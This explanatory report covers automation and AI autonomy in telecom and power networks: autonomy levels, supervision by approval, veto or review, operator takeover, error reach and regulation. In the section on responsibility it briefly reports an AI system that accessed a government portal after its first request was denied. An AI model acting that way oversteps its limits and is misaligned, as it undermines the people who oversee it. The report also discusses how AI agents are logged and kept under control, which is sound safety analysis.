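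3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* also has a category for tasks that people and the system perform together, but how they divide the work depends on the case. A task could count as shared whether staff have to approve every action or only receive a message about it.

The levels also don't measure danger. TM Forum places closed loops that follow fixed rules at Level 2, which would include a protection relay, even though it detects a fault and opens a breaker with nobody involved. That makes sense if engineers made the decision when they chose the relay's setting. But a wrong setting shared by hundreds of relays could do far more harm than a Level 4 agent that adjusts one cell.

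### Where operators stood in 2026

A Level 4 certificate covers one kind of task in one part of a network. Examples in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* include managing faults in the radio network, managing them in the core, and saving energy. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that TM Forum's table limits Level 4 to "select scenarios", a detail that rarely appears in press releases.

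The Australian operator NBN Co earned its certificate in June 2026 for keeping fixed wireless service working during atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it. According to Ericsson, which supplied the system, the agent needs no human intervention in the standard workflow. This does not establish how often cases fall outside that workflow or who handles them. TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reports that the Malaysian operator DNB and Ericsson received a Level 4 certificate for radio faults in November.

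TM Forum reported 40 validations for 17 operators in June 2026. It awarded more than 35 at an event in November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reported 35 at the same event a year earlier. An operator with two certified tasks may still be at Level 2 or 3 overall.

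Results vary widely among surveys of whole companies. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, reported in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum says most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. The consulting firm Accenture found 79% still at Level 0 or 1. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* puts 6% at Level 4, and its figures imply another 22% at Level 3.

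TM Forum and Accenture can't both be right about the same group of companies. Their samples may differ, and companies that rate themselves can score themselves too highly. TM Forum has concluded that its own scoring tool is too subjective. The forecasts differ even more. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, while Accenture found that only 22% expect to reach it by then.

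Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators that the research firm TeckNexus tracks had removed the human reviewer from exceptional cases. Many trials also never reach a live network, according to Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026).

### The case for more autonomy and the case for less

Speed is the oldest argument for autonomy. According to TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), one reason operators automate is that new technology needs faster responses than manual processes can provide. The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout argued similarly when it recommended automating Spain's shunt reactors.

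The number of changes a network needs can be a reason to automate them, even when speed is not. T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said that its autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected where the power had failed. At five minutes each, those adjustments would have taken an engineer 2,500 hours. China Mobile reports that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut maintenance staffing by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. Both companies' figures are self-reported and don't include how many of the automatic changes were mistakes.

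Automation can also reduce human error. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, Niall Murphy argues that people who perform an action hundreds of times won't do it the same way each time, which leads to mistakes. The outages at Rogers and T-Mobile support this, since both began with errors staff made while changing router settings.

But consistency also spreads mistakes. Murphy's chapter describes a program at Google that erased the disks of machines due for retirement. After an interrupted run, it received an empty list of machines, which it treated as an instruction to erase all machines. Within minutes, it had wiped the machines in Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of popular data close to users. Google's main data centres took over and few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took about two days. An engineer erasing machines by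 hand would probably have noticed the mistake after the first few. TM Forum's *Trust and assurance* similarly warns that greater autonomy could magnify AI malfunctions.

Autonomy can also make responsibility unclear. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why, or whether it stayed within its limits. Pearce cites an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. Suppose an agent from one supplier misreads an alarm from another supplier's router, and an employee approves the repair after a quick look. Without a good record, nobody can tell whether the alarm, the agent or the approval was at fault.

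TM Forum promotes Level 4 autonomy. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the organization also urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. These positions are compatible because an agent can make every decision about one task in a few cells without having the power to change anything else.

### Approval, veto and review

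Staff can supervise a controller in three ways. With prior approval, the controller proposes an action and waits until somebody accepts it. With a veto, it announces the action and goes ahead after a set time unless somebody stops it. With after-the-fact review, it acts immediately and staff examine the record later. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished approval from veto in a ten-level scale of automation.

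The choice between approval and veto determines what happens when nobody responds. Suppose a storm produces 200 switching plans in an hour, and the one person on duty can check only 60 of them, at a minute each. If plans need prior approval, the other 140 wait and their customers stay without power. If plans proceed unless vetoed within five minutes, those 140 go ahead unchecked. Approval is better if a wrong action could injure a repair crew, and a veto is better if delay is the main danger.

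Approval can also turn into a formality. If one plan in 500 is wrong and a person checks ten a day, a bad plan appears about once every 50 days. Someone who has approved hundreds of good plans in a row may stop looking carefully. An operator can measure this by occasionally inserting deliberately wrong plans that cannot reach a switch and counting how often staff reject them.

People can review actions such as clearing a short circuit only afterwards. These reviews can prevent another outage if the records are more detailed than the five-minute samples that Spain's operator used to assess voltage control. TM Forum's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* argues that operators need to be able to trace and explain AI decisions to satisfy internal and external auditors. A log of the data an agent received and the commands it sent is better evidence than the agent's explanation, because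 a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

### Whether staff can take over in time

Many designs rely on staff to step in when automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. But Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

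Taking over from the automation is hard because skills fade without practice and because operators need a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that staff in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no such preparation. The automation may also have compensated for the fault up to its limit, hiding it from staff until it was already serious.

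A recent estimate makes Bainbridge's argument more pressing. According to Fierce Network, some telecommunication operators estimate that they could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without human intervention. If 20 engineers now handle 1,000 tickets a month, each handles 50. With software resolving 95% of them, each engineer would handle two or three a month, probably the hardest ones. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

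The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows that operators need to know there is a problem as well as have time to respond. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed at about 2:14 p.m., and control-room staff did not realise it for more than an hour. Three major lines tripped between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. A fourth tripped just before 4:06 p.m., after which nobody could stop the blackout from spreading. The Task Force's simulations indicated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth trip could have prevented the blackout. Staff had an hour after the first trip to do this, but didn't know they needed to.

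Experiments on automation give mixed results. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that people performed better with more automation while it worked but worse when it failed, especially if it had been choosing actions and not just presenting information. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant staff in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it.

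The second study is closer to conditions in a grid control room because its participants were professionals who knew their plant. Bainbridge's warning about attention may therefore apply less to trained crews than to laboratory volunteers. But a simulator session lasts only hours, so it can't show how skills fade over years of watching a reliable system.

These outages suggest that staff struggle more with diagnosing a problem than with reacting quickly. Staff around Boise in 1996 recognised the problem and acted in time. T-Mobile's engineers misread their outage, and staff in North Macedonia did not remove the cause of the high voltage despite having hours to act. A network operator that relies on staff to take over should therefore rehearse misleading failures, with missing alarms and wrong data, as well as obvious ones. It could also let staff handle a small share of routine faults by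 hand, although affected customers would wait longer.

### When one error can reach 100 feeders

Suppose a distribution company is deciding whether FLISR software may restore power without approval. In a typical operation, the software restores 5,000 customers 45 minutes sooner than a crew could, which saves 225,000 customer-minutes of outage. In one operation out of 500, it makes a local error that damages equipment and cuts off 10,000 customers for four hours. That adds 2.4 million customer-minutes of outage, but the average is only 4,800 per operation, far less than the software saves, so automation is clearly the better choice.

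Now suppose the error lies in something that every feeder shares, such as a load-estimation program. During a storm it strikes 100 feeders at once and costs 240 million customer-minutes. If this happened once in 500 operations, the average cost would be 480,000, more than twice the saving. Automation breaks even when

*p* × 240,000,000 = 225,000,

where *p* is the chance of such an error per operation. That gives a *p* of about 1 in 1,070.

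| Feeders that one error can affect | Cost of the error, in customer-minutes | Average cost per operation at 1 error in 500 | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 4,800 | About 1 in 11 |
| 5 | 12 million | 24,000 | About 1 in 53 |
| 100 | 240 million | 480,000 | About 1 in 1,070 |

The company would find it hard to prove that the software's error rate is better than break-even. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 3,200 independent operations without a widespread error, about 12 times as many as the U.S. Department of Energy studied at five utilities in a year. Limiting how far an error can spread would be easier. If the software needed approval to continue after switching five feeders in an hour, even one error in 500 would leave automation well ahead. However, in a real storm, customers on the sixth feeder would have to wait for a person to approve the switching.

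If every operation needs approval and each approval takes five minutes, the 5,000 customers lose 25,000 customer-minutes per operation. Local errors account for only 4,800, so even a reviewer who caught all of them would not make up for the delay. An error that strikes 100 feeders once in 2,000 operations accounts for an average of 120,000 customer-minutes per operation. A reviewer who caught half of these errors would save 60,000, enough to justify the delay, but one who caught a tenth would save only 12,000. A reviewer who sees the same faulty load estimate as the software would probably catch closer to a tenth.

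These averages weight every customer-minute equally. A blackout across 100 feeders is probably worse per minute than many small ones, because neighbours can't help each other and backup batteries at hospitals and radio sites run down. If the company counted each minute of a widespread outage twice, the break-even rate would fall to about 1 in 2,130.

### Time, reversibility, reach and data

Reach matters most in the example, but other conditions also affect how much autonomy is reasonable. One is whether staff have enough time to understand the problem as well as press a button. Another is whether anyone can reverse the action. Staff can reopen a switch in seconds, but they can't quickly replace a burnt-out transformer, and they may be unable to reverse a command that cuts off their own access to the equipment.

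The controller and the supervisor both need good data. Human approval adds most when the person has a separate source of information, such as a crew at the site. Any estimate of how much of the network a controller can affect should include every device that shares the same software, settings or data.

| Action | Time available | Reversible? | Reach of an error | Data | Reasonable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
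| A relay clears a short circuit | A few cycles | Usually, by reclosing | One line, or many if relays share a wrong setting | Direct local measurement | Approve the settings beforehand, review each trip afterwards |
| Software re-supplies part of a feeder | Minutes | Usually | One or two feeders | Load estimate may be too low | Automatic with a safety margin and a cap, otherwise approval |
| An agent retunes cells around a failed one | Minutes | Yes, if it has saved the old settings | A few cells | Alarms may mislead | Veto |
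| An agent shuts down a link during an unexplained outage | Minutes to hours | Perhaps not, if staff need the link | A whole region | Poor | Approval by someone with a separate view of the network |
| A program installs new settings at 100 sites | Days | Yes, but perhaps after the harm | All 100 sites | Depends on earlier tests | Approval, then release in stages |

The table doesn't separate fixed rules from AI. An AI agent may need tighter limits because engineers can't list everything it might do, but a fixed rule with a wide reach and poor data can be more dangerous than an AI agent with a narrow reach and good data.

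### What the law requires

Some existing laws apply to a disturbance or a type of equipment, regardless of the technology involved, while others apply only to AI.

| Rule | Does it reach fixed-rule automation? | Does it reach AI? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's standard for remedial action schemes | Yes | Yes, if the AI performs the same function |
| Outage reporting in the United States and the EU | Yes | Yes |
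| The EU AI Act's high-risk duties | No | Only when the AI is a safety component |
| New York's reporting requirement for utilities | No | Yes |

NERC's standard PRC-012-2 is the most detailed of these. Before putting a remedial action scheme into service or changing its function, the owner must send a description to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator reviews it, normally within four months, and the owner must resolve any problems and obtain approval. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years and check whether it interferes with other schemes or protection systems. Owners must analyse every operation or failure to operate, normally within 120 days, and correct any defects. They must also test each scheme every six years, or every 12 if its failure couldn't contribute to a cascade or similar instability.

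This standard is enforceable, unlike NERC's 2026 alert on data centres. It covers much of what a good autonomy policy needs, including interactions and review after each use. But it defines these schemes as responses to "predetermined" conditions and leaves out load-shedding relays, reclosing and automatic generation control, some of which have their own standards. A learned controller that tripped a generator when a certain line failed would fit the definition, but it is less clear whether the definition includes one that chose its own response to conditions nobody had listed. NERC's standards also concentrate on the high-voltage grid, so they do not cover most FLISR systems.

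The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when its maker intends it as a safety component in supplying electricity or managing critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecommunication networks. Makers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records and build in logging. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The company that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

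The Act bases oversight on the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context, so it doesn't require a person to approve each action. This is sensible for controllers that must act in milliseconds. But a stop function helps only if staff can still reach it during an outage.

The Act's introductory text describes safety components narrowly, as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned program that warns of dangerous overheating would probably qualify, but an operator could argue that a learned controller that routinely switches lines doesn't, because it is part of normal operation. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so its high-risk duties wouldn't have covered the relays in Spain or the dip counters in Virginia.

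These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amended date for this group is 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly.

Outage reporting rules apply regardless of the cause. In the United States, telecommunication operators generally must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 users for half an hour. A final report is due within 30 days. Grid companies must alert the Department of Energy within an hour of events such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of firm demand for 15 minutes or more. In the EU, the network security directive NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within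 72 hours and a final report a month later.

These reports are most useful for large failures. If a controller makes a dangerous decision and staff stop it after ten minutes, regulators may never learn of it, even though the same error could later cause a blackout. A separate NERC standard partly fills this gap for protection relays on the high-voltage grid by requiring owners to determine whether each trip was correct, even if no customer lost power. Regulators could ask for similar records of AI agents' rejected and reversed actions.

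New York has begun by requiring utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The state's Public Service Commission voted for the requirement on 17 September 2026 (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). Utilities have to explain what they use AI for and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November. The review covers gas, water and electric companies (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

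*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that utilities already use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service told the commission that growing reliance on AI in critical infrastructure is a risk that did not exist a few years ago. The distinction between types of model is helpful, but the commission would learn more about the risk of cascading failures if it also asked which systems can act without approval, how many customers one error could affect, and whether several utilities use the same software. It could ask the same questions about fixed-rule automation.
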